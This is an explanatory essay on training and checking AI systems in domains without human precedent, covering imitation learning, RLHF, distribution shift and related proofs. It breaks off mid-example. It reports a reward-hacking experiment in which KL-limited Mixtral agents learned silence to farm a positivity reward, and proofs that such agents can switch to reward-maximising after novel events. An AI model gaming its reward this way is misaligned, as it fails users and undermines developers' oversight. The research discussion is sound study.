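# Training and Evaluating AI in Domains Without Human Precedent

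## What it means for a domain to have no human precedent

Artificial intelligence systems learn mostly from people. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is first trained on a huge amount of human writing. A warehouse robot may start with recordings of a person steering its arm. Before releasing either, developers usually check it against answers or scores that people have produced. Both the training and the checks depend on people having done similar things before. A *domain without human precedent* is a setting with no record of people facing the decisions the system must make. For instance, nobody has yet governed a town on Mars, so there is no record of the decisions involved or their results.

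Developers partly bring this problem on themselves by seeking systems that can do what human records don't cover, such as proving open theorems and finding treatments no doctor has thought of. The problem also arises by accident, when a system in ordinary use meets circumstances that its developers did not foresee. In both situations, it matters how far developers can use human records to guide and check the system, and what they could use instead.

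### What people supply

Human experience data comes in three forms: records of what people did (demonstrations), records of what they thought of some output (feedback), and human writing.

*Imitation learning* uses the demonstrations to train a system to predict and copy what the demonstrator did in each situation. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, developers collect pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it, and fit a model π that gives every possible action a probability. Training lowers the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, which raises the probability the model gives to the actions the person took. Imitation learning is useful because a demonstration can convey skills that nobody knows how to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

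A drawback of learning from demonstrations is that the demonstrator sets the standard. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds that the learner is generally not meant to outperform the expert, though it reviews some methods that try to. Demonstrations also leave out information. In an example adapted from the same paper, a learner at a crossroads receives the driver's choice, "turn right", but not how close the decision was.

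Language models learn to write in much the same way. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is whatever the author wrote next. A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a note about the calendar for 2009.

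Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, and much of that has relied on feedback. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *human-feedback training*, usually abbreviated RLHF, the reward comes from a model fitted to human judgements. Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022:

1. Developers train the raw model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it responds in the right format.
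2. People compare outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. From the comparisons developers fit a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to score outputs that no human has scored.
3. The language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out:

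P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

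The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every answer's score changes no prediction. The scores therefore rank the answers without showing whether the best one is any good. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which a system raises its score without a matching improvement in the quality the score was meant to track. This danger probably grows as the reward model has to score answers less like the ones people compared.

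People also supply the standard for judging AI systems. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are exams, which *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as questions with known answers that humans have annotated; the score is the share the model gets right. Others compare the system with people who are given the same tasks, and report whether it does better or finishes faster. An exam needs someone who already knows the answers, and a human baseline needs someone who can at least attempt the task. *UQ* builds its test from unsolved questions on the Stack Exchange websites, so it has no answer key and loses the easy automatic marking that makes exams convenient. It lacks *ground truth*, the correct answer or true result against which to check a judgement.

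### Where the record runs out

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats both as draws from probability distributions over inputs and correct outputs, and counts any difference between the two distributions as a shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same, as when a driving system trained in summer encounters the same road signs under snow. Under semantic shift, the relation between input and output changes, for example because the system encounters an object unlike anything in its training set.

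Good results in training say less about such situations than one might hope. Call the training distribution P, the distribution in use Q, and write R for the true error rate on each. Developers can observe only the error on their training sample, R̂. The amount by which this figure misleads them splits into two parts:

R(Q) − R̂(P) = [R(Q) − R(P)] + [R(P) − R̂(P)]

The last bracket is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data of the same kind. Such data does not reduce R(Q) − R(P), the extra term that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, attributes to the shift. According to the book, whether low error in training implies low error elsewhere always depends on how the environments the developers observed relate to the one where the system ends up. A developer who has no data from Q has to assume that relation.

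*Coverage* is the extent to which the recorded data contain the situations and actions the new system will produce. The survey *Physical AI* warns that a robot can copy its demonstrations with very little error and still fail at the task, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot reaches while acting. The survey also distinguishes variety from repetition, since a thousand recordings in one kitchen are no substitute for recordings in many kitchens. Demonstrations are still useful where they exist, and the survey reports tasks that systems trained on them solved but the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. In a domain without precedent, coverage of the decisions that matter is zero.

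An obvious alternative is an *outcome reward*, which is measured from the consequences of an action. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that systems should learn from their own experience. It calls an outcome reward a grounded reward and contrasts it with human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. In one of its examples, an expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging the cake, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies an outcome reward. People can therefore be the source of either kind of reward, depending on whether they judge the action before or after seeing its consequences.

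### Will it work, and would people want it?

Someone who acts without precedent may not know what the action will cause (the causal gap) or whether people would want the result (the value gap), and closing one gap does not help close the other.

Go has no value gap, because the rules determine who has won, and the only difficulty is working out which moves lead to a win. A drug that abolished grief could present the reverse case. If long trials had established all of its effects on the body and on behaviour, there would be no causal gap. It would still be an open question whether people should want a life without grief, and further trials of the drug's effects would not answer it.

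Human records tend to mix forecasts with wishes. A person who prefers one medical answer to another is predicting that the treatment will help and also expressing a wish for that kind of help, but the comparison records only a single choice. A reward model trained on such choices learns both together. If it goes wrong in a new domain, developers cannot tell from the score alone whether the raters would have misjudged the consequences or they themselves have misjudged what the raters want.

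Outcome rewards help with the causal gap, but they help with the value gap only after someone has decided which outcome to count. Silver and Sutton give the example of an assistant asked to improve a user's fitness, with a reward based on his heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The measurements are facts, but treating them as a measure of fitness, and fitness as worth the effort, is a human judgement. Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust the choice of measure over time, so they do not claim to eliminate such judgements.

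### Three cases

What can replace human records depends most on how much time and how many resources it takes to see an action's results. Domains without precedent fall into three groups on this basis.

In case (a), outcomes can be measured quickly and cheaply. For example, no archive holds the right move for a Go position outside all recorded play, but a program can play the position out to the end, see who wins, and try again as often as its computers allow, and its mistakes do no harm. Programs learned Go this way, by playing against themselves. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which the physicist Kyle Cranmer drew a similar boundary. He said reinforcement learning should do well where experiments are fast and essentially free, whereas experiments on a physical system take time and money even when they break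 nothing.

In case (b), outcomes can be measured only late, or only after irreversible harm. A new type of drug may pass its early tests but turn out years later to have harmed patients who took it. If a large engineering project tried to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, there would be no second planet on which to test an alternative. Irreversible harm can also be immediate. Harris reports an example from Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. A learning system could in principle control the magnets that keep the protons on course, but a mistake would be apparent at once because the protons would hit the wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, who sat on the same panel, agreed that the method should be used where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them before it makes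 big ones.

In case (c), there is no agreed standard of a good outcome. One example is designing institutions for a society that does not yet exist, such as the voting rules and property law of a permanent settlement on Mars. The people who will live under these institutions have not been born, so nobody can ask them what they want, and the institutions will shape what they come to want. A century later, observers could agree on every measurement, such as income, life expectancy and voter turnout, and still disagree about whether the design was good because they weigh the measurements differently.

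Benchmark designers understandably tend to avoid case (c). *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a collection of research problems, some of which have no authoritative answer when the evaluation begins. The quality of that work becomes clear as outside evidence and real-world results come in, which is a sensible way to handle the slower kind of case (b). But the team required a measurable rubric for every candidate problem and rejected those whose success conditions amounted to unstructured expert judgement. A high score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that a system can design institutions well.

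Cases (a), (b) and (c) describe decisions more than whole fields, and one project can contain all three. For the grief drug, finding a molecule that binds to the right receptor in a dish is case (a), judging its safety over thirty years is case (b), and deciding whether to give it to the bereaved is, at least in part, case (c).

### Degrees of precedent

Almost every new domain has some familiar parts. A bridge longer than any before it still consists of steel, whose strength engineers know. The Martian settlement would have budgets, courts and quarrels between neighbours, all of which have ample precedent. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list as an advantage of imitation learning that a model can apply patterns learned from an expert's behaviour to cases the expert never covered, provided that they are structurally similar to the old ones. There are hints of the same thing in mathematics.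 *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested AI systems on 82 unresolved research questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, and linked their results to familiar mathematical moves, such as changing how a problem is represented or extending finite results to a general argument. However, AI models assigned the scores, and the reported solutions still need independent expert review.

Familiar parts can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Two medicines that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and we may not be able to tell this even from complete information about each one. So the dispute is about when familiarity with the parts is enough.

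On the optimistic view, nearly every new situation breaks down into parts people have met before, and a system trained on enough of the human record can recombine those parts much as people do. On this view, simulation and measured outcomes can also provide information about consequences that the record lacks, and people's existing values will extend to the results.

The pessimistic answer is that many rules of action and many sets of values fit everything people have done so far but imply different actions in the future. More records of the same kind cannot show which of them is right, and in cases (b) and (c) evidence from outcomes will arrive too late or not at all.

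The blogger Scott Alexander's well-known essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* describes the pessimist's worry about values. People who apply the word "happiness" to the same everyday cases may have learned different concepts, one based on quality of life and another on positive emotion. Nobody notices the difference in familiar cases, where the two concepts agree, but they lead to different answers in cases far from everyday experience. Alexander thinks morality behaves the same way, with rival moral systems mostly agreeing on ordinary cases because they all grew out of those cases. The analogy doesn't show how far from ordinary life the disagreement starts. If it starts only in science-fictional extremes, the optimist needn't worry about it for a long time.

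Some developers are relying on something close to the optimistic view. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company's AI model, Claude, should behave. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a human being, can be ethical in practice without first resolving the hard questions of philosophy. It wants Claude to act in ways that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible, which assumes that people can still recognise sensible conduct in settings they have never seen. In the same passage, Anthropic gives broad safety priority over Claude's own ethics. Its main stated reason is the worry that its attempt to give Claude good enough values will fail.

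## Proofs about acting outside the recorded data

Proofs can settle part of the dispute between the optimist and the pessimist. They show exactly which assumptions would make old data a reliable guide to new situations, and sometimes that no method could work without those assumptions. They don't show whether the assumptions hold on Mars or for a new drug, so most of the work described below involves checking them.

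### How copying errors build up

Behavioural cloning trains a system to copy an expert's actions in the situations the expert met. Once the system acts by itself, its own actions determine what it meets next. For example, a car might learn to steer from drivers who always kept to the middle of the lane. If a small mistake takes the car closer to the verge than any of them went, it has no recorded steering to copy there, so it becomes more likely to make a second mistake that takes it further out. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound in this way and proved an upper bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the task.

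Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert's policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, and π is the copy's policy. J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of steps on which the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations *the expert* meets. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10. If errors did not lead to more errors, it would be about Tε, or 0.1.

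In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, which is possible because ε is an average over 100 steps. The copy would then go wrong on that step in 10% of runs. If a wrong first step ruins every later step, each of those runs has a loss of 100, and the average loss over all runs is 10. If the errors were spread evenly over the run, the average loss would be about 5.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles the way language models write. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own earlier outputs. Putting the same two numbers into Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes per hundred items. These are constructed cases, and a real system whose mistakes are easy to correct may make far fewer.

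Ross and colleagues proposed a repair called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Developers train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. They run that policy and record the situations it reaches, including those its own mistakes led to.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Developers add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train the next policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

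After enough rounds, the procedure produces a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured in the situations that the learned policies reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can get the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert can't recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

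Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods in both. The expert was a person for a racing game and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros. So a program can replace the human expert if it can work out good actions for itself, which is much easier in a game than in most other settings.

In a domain without precedent, step 3 is the obvious problem. Developers could still ask a city official on Earth what she would do at each point in the life of a Martian town, and DAgger would teach the system her answers. But the bound only limits how much worse the system does than she would. If her guesses are bad, the system may imitate them almost perfectly and still govern badly. Irreversible harm is a separate problem, because it makes u large and because step 2 requires developers to let flawed policies run to see where they go. Cohen, Hutter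 and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier proofs about imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so that a driving system, for example, would get a new car after every crash.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

If running the new policy is too dangerous, developers can try to estimate its results from records of an older one. The standard method is importance weighting:

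estimated value = (1/n) Σ [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × r

The sum runs over n records, each containing a situation s, the action a that the old policy took, and the result r. The ratio corrects for the difference in how often the two policies would choose that action. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the new one would always take it, each record of the action gets weight 100, because it represents about a hundred situations.

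Such an estimate is correct on average but can be very imprecise. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, its old policy gave a certain treatment to a random 1% of patients, and the treatment works half the time. Only about 100 records involve the treatment, and the resulting estimate is about as uncertain as one from 50 direct trials. The imprecision grows quickly for sequences of actions, because the weights multiply. If the old policy chose the required action half the time at each step, a run that follows a 20-step plan to the end gets a weight of 2²⁰, and only about one recorded run in a million does so.

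If the old policy never took an action, the method cannot estimate its effect. The ratio would have zero in its denominator, and there would be no records to put in the sum. The hospital's files would look the same whether the treatment cured everybody or killed everybody. The method therefore requires coverage, which strictly means that the old policy gave some probability to every action the new one would take. The old probabilities must also be right, and nothing unrecorded can affect both the choice and the result. If doctors tended to give the treatment to patients who looked strong, and didn't write that down, the weights will not correct for it.

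To get beyond an untried action, developers have to assume some connection between it and the actions that people have tried, for instance that chemically similar drugs have similar effects. Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and colleagues examined assumptions of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). In their setting, a learning program gets labelled examples from an old domain and only unlabelled ones from the new domain. They considered three assumptions:

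- The correct label for any given input is the same in both domains (covariate shift).
- The inputs in the two domains look similar, as judged by the distinctions the program's models can draw.
- At least one of the available models has a low error rate in both domains.

They proved that the first assumption and only one of the others are not enough to guarantee success. Every learning algorithm fails on some tasks that satisfy those two assumptions.

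A toy case shows why. Suppose the old photographs contain only green tomatoes, all labelled unripe, and red ones, all labelled ripe. The new photographs contain only yellow tomatoes. A rule that calls yellow tomatoes ripe fits every old label, and so does a rule that calls them unripe. Whichever rule is correct, a given tomato's label never changes and a simple colour rule is right everywhere, so the first and third assumptions hold. But an algorithm that has seen no labelled yellow tomatoes has to guess between the two rules, and if it guesses wrong, it mislabels every new photograph.

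Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones is unreliable. It can greatly improve results on one task and greatly worsen them on another, even when the data available to the algorithm look the same in both.

A domain without precedent will often violate the similarity assumption, and nobody can check the third assumption without labels from the new domain. However, impossibility theorems concern the worst case. They show that success must depend on something besides the data, such as regularities in physics or in human society. An optimist can reply that many such regularities exist, which I think is a fair reply for bridges but a much weaker one for voting rules.

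The same difficulty affects learning from human comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao assumed that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose between answers according to the logistic formula described earlier. Under these assumptions, the fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only for combinations of features on which the compared answers differed.

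Suppose the score of a medical answer depends on its accuracy and its bluntness, and the two answers in every comparison were equally blunt. Bluntness then cancels out of the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B), so even a million comparisons would not show how much people mind it. If the system later produces a far blunter answer than any in the data, that answer's score will depend on an arbitrary weight on bluntness.

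Zhu and colleagues proved that choosing the action with the highest fitted score can fail for this reason, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic method, which scores each policy at the low end of its plausible range, does well if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's actions. If they don't, the method tends to choose actions similar to those people have already compared. This is prudent, but it gives up much of what developers wanted from a new domain. The proof also assumes that the relevant features are known, but in a new domain somebody would first have to discover them.

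### What happens after an unprecedented event

Developers of language models already try to keep their systems near the data. During human-feedback training they usually penalise the model for departing from a *base policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / β(a)]

Here π is the new policy, β is the base policy, and the divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the base policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always takes it, the KL divergence is about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite, so a limit on KL divergence rules out any action the base policy would never take.

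Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examined how well this limit works when the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do. They assume that the reward is imperfect and that nearly maximizing it would be dangerous, so the limit has to prevent that.

They first observe that a system can be close to a good imitation of a person without being close to the person. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but an imitator trained on her behaviour gives pressing it a probability of 1%. A new system that presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the operator.

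Their Theorem 1 concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of careful prediction. This imitator considers every program that might describe the person's behaviour. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that computes x, and let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes, while its divergence from the imitator stays below

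d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

apart from a constant factor for units. U is the reward function, v is the reward the policy has to beat, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The amount of human data does not appear in the formula, and neither does how safely the people behaved.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions.
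2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards takes actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which it needs to describe E, the reward and the search for good actions. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
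5. When E happens, such variants together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight. A system that switches to maximising reward therefore incurs a divergence of at most Δ bits, and it does so only once.

If Δ were 20 bits (chosen for easy arithmetic), the share would be about one in a million, and the departure would use about 14 nats of the system's allowance. The system could also copy the imitator exactly until E happened, saving its whole allowance for that moment. This quantifies the pessimist's argument about rival rules that fit the same past. Departing from human behaviour uses little of the allowance whenever both the new event and the reward are simple to describe.

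Proposition 2 shows that more data helps very little, even though it uses up some of the simple events. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. The proof uses the fact that the arrival of a new time step is always unprecedented, and that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after a million steps, step 10^100 is still to come.

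No system will run for 10^100 steps, so the proposition alone is not much cause for alarm. In practice, the risk depends on how often simple new events occur while a system is in use. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This example makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't measure how simple those events are in the theorem's sense.

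Cohen and colleagues also considered replacing the limit on KL divergence with one on total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently. This does not fix the problem, because the only actions that gain probability under that limit are ones that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### A test with a language model

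Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent had a total KL allowance of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

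The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the rating program scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Agents used much of their allowance early on to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation.

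An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the human writing than from the model trained on it, as the theory predicts. When they doubled the length of the conversation without changing the allowance, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Limiting the average divergence per token would therefore not solve the problem.

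GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts in pairs. It judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons (± 3.6 points) and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% (± 4.1).

This supports part of the theory. There were only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The set-up also had no equivalent of waiting for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether high-reward behaviour is simple in general. They offer the result as one explanation of reward-model over-optimisation.

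Real neural networks can also fail in nearly the opposite way. The ideal imitator remains uncertain in new situations, but Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that common neural imitators become overconfident there. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the network's predicted uncertainty was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

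This matters because, for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies they studied, the penalty for departing from the imitator's preferred action includes the squared difference divided by 2σ², where σ is the imitator's uncertainty. A difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty if σ is 0.1, but 5,000 nats if σ is 0.001. If σ is tiny in situations unlike the recorded data, the system is pushed strongly to copy the imitator where the imitator's actions have no basis in the data. Rudner and colleagues got much better results from an imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Developers relying on a KL limit would therefore need to know whether their own imitator is too certain or too uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and they can't learn this from its good performance in familiar ones.

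### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 using a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed two years earlier. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. Where the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the person with the remaining probability.

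For example, if one model gives "turn left" 60% and "turn right" 40%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator takes each action 40% of the time and asks for help the other 20%. If one model gives "turn left" 100% and the other gives "turn right" 100%, the imitator always asks for help.

This blocks the argument behind Theorem 1. If the true description of the person is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than she would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person, and it cannot do anything she would never do. The 2024 paper summarizes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

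Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the requests for help become rarer over time, and that events which would be very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. They illustrated the method with a made-up travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps no client wanted anything, so the rate of asking per recommendation was higher than the rate per step.

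The proven limit on requests, which applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, is far looser than that result. With the toy example's settings, and assuming its half a million models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem places no useful restriction on a run of that length. The method also assumes that the person's true policy is exactly one of the models it considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues still had no practical way to approximate the imitator for large language models.

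Even a practical version would need someone to ask. In the proofs, this is the demonstrator, whose policy supplies an action for every possible history, including those nobody has lived through. A real person can always give an answer too, but in a domain without precedent she may be guessing, and the proofs guarantee only that events will go roughly as they would have with her in charge.

That could still be worth having. If the main fear is that a system will seize control of its own reward, the right person to ask is someone who would never do so, even if she knows little about Mars. Her answers are much less useful for the causal gap, since even a committee of doctors doesn't know what a new type of drug will do over thirty years. Where trials are quick and harmless, as in case (a), the system could run an experiment instead of asking, although the theorems don't cover this. In case (c),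 the people best able to answer may not have been born yet.

There may also be no time to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues allow the system to refuse to act when no one is available, but doing nothing is also a choice, and it can be unsafe, as when a car stops in the fast lane or a controller stops adjusting the magnets of a particle accelerator.

### Treating requirements as a sample

In a newer approach, developers write down many specific requirements, train the system on some of them, and test whether it generalises to the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose this in *Alignment via Generalization* and call the framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how performance on a sample carries over to the population it was drawn from.

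Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss ℓ measures how badly the system does on an example, D is the distribution that examples are drawn from, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to make the system unlikely to violate a randomly chosen requirement. Exceeding a requirement gets no extra credit, so the system cannot make up for failing one requirement by exceeding another.

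Their main example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, people vary harmlessly in how far left or right they drive, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting this variation slightly better. Model A does this, but assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard when one appears. Model B predicts ordinary driving a little less well but handles hazards properly.

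Some invented numbers show how A can have the lower imitation loss overall. Suppose A's loss is lower by 0.01 in ordinary situations, hazards make up one situation in 100,000, and B gives the correct manoeuvre a probability of 99%. A's extra loss in a hazard is then log(0.99/0.5), or about 0.68. Averaged over all situations, that is about 0.000007, more than a thousand times smaller than A's advantage on ordinary roads. If handling hazards were a separate requirement, A would fail it however rare hazards are. A separate requirement can also correct for faults in the human record. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, and a faithful imitator would do the same.

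Theorem 1 of the paper gives the amount of testing needed to find out whether success on the training requirements carries over. For each requirement, the test takes the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, squares it, and counts it as zero if the system passes. It then compares the average of these scores on fresh requirements with the average on the training requirements. To estimate the difference to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

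N = 8 log(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each,

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and confidence of 95%, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The test also makes the same number of draws from the training requirements, so it uses 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples in all.

An error of 0.1 is less precise than it sounds, because the scores are squares. A system that exceeded the threshold by 0.3 on every fresh requirement would score only 0.09, which this test might not distinguish from zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method whose total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

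They also offer a test that needs fewer resources, for developers who only want to catch clear failures. The test accepts a system only if the system passes every sampled requirement. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

All these figures hold only if the fresh requirements are independent draws from the population that developers care about. That may be close enough to true for a company testing cars on familiar roads. In a domain without precedent, however, the requirements are drawn only from what today's engineers, or a program they have set to the task, can think of. Suppose nobody has imagined 5% of what will eventually matter, and the system fails at all of it. All 3,506 requirements would come from the other 95%, and the result would look just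 as good. The untried hospital treatment raised the same problem, except that the missing data there concerned actions rather than requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution. They list as open problems how to construct that distribution and how many training requirements a system needs before it can be expected to satisfy new ones. Besides a written requirement, the test needs examples with measurable losses. Developers might get these from a simulator for a Martian airlock, but for the settlement's property law, an example of case (c), they would first have to agree on a loss and a threshold.

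Developers can partly test the assumption by having a second team write requirements without seeing the first team's list. If the system fails the second list more often, the first was too narrow. If it does equally well on both, the teams may still share blind spots, a danger Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua raise about using AI to generate requirements. A harder test would take the safety requirements engineers wrote before an earlier technology came into use and count how many of the later accidents they covered. A first settlement on Mars has no accident reports yet, so its planners would have to use the figure from aircraft or nuclear power without knowing whether it applies.

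## Arguments about inferring human values for new situations

Developers who can't list every requirement in advance could instead have a system infer what people want from their behavior and apply that to cases nobody listed. Copying a person's actions gives no guidance in situations where she has never acted, but her reasons for acting may still apply. If we know that a fisherwoman goes to sea for the money, we can guess how she'd respond to a new kind of boat.

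A plan to infer human values for a new situation from observed choices could fail because those choices fit several different sets of values. It could also fail because people have no settled values about the new situation, so there is nothing to infer.

### Many values fit the same choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* turns reinforcement learning around, starting from a person's behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the exact condition that such a reward must meet in a world with finitely many states:

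P\* V ≥ P_a V, for every alternative action a

V lists the value of each state, which is the total reward a person can expect from there if she keeps behaving as observed, with later rewards counting for less. P\* contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the action she takes, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities under action a. In words, she could never expect to end up somewhere better by acting differently.

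A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because then all behaviour scores the same. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers. They preferred rewards under which departing from the observed behaviour would score much worse, and they penalised large rewards. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but the observed behaviour is not evidence for them.

Rival rewards that both look sensible are more dangerous than a reward of zero, which developers can easily spot and discard. Suppose that each morning the fisherwoman either goes to sea or stays ashore to mend nets. Mending nets is worth 1.2 to her. At sea, she has an equal chance of a full net and an empty one. Under reward A, she enjoys the trip itself, so it is worth 1 whatever she catches. Under reward B, she cares only about the catch, so a full net is worth 2 and an empty one is worth 0. A trip is worth 1 on average under both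 rewards, so we would expect her to stay ashore under either one.

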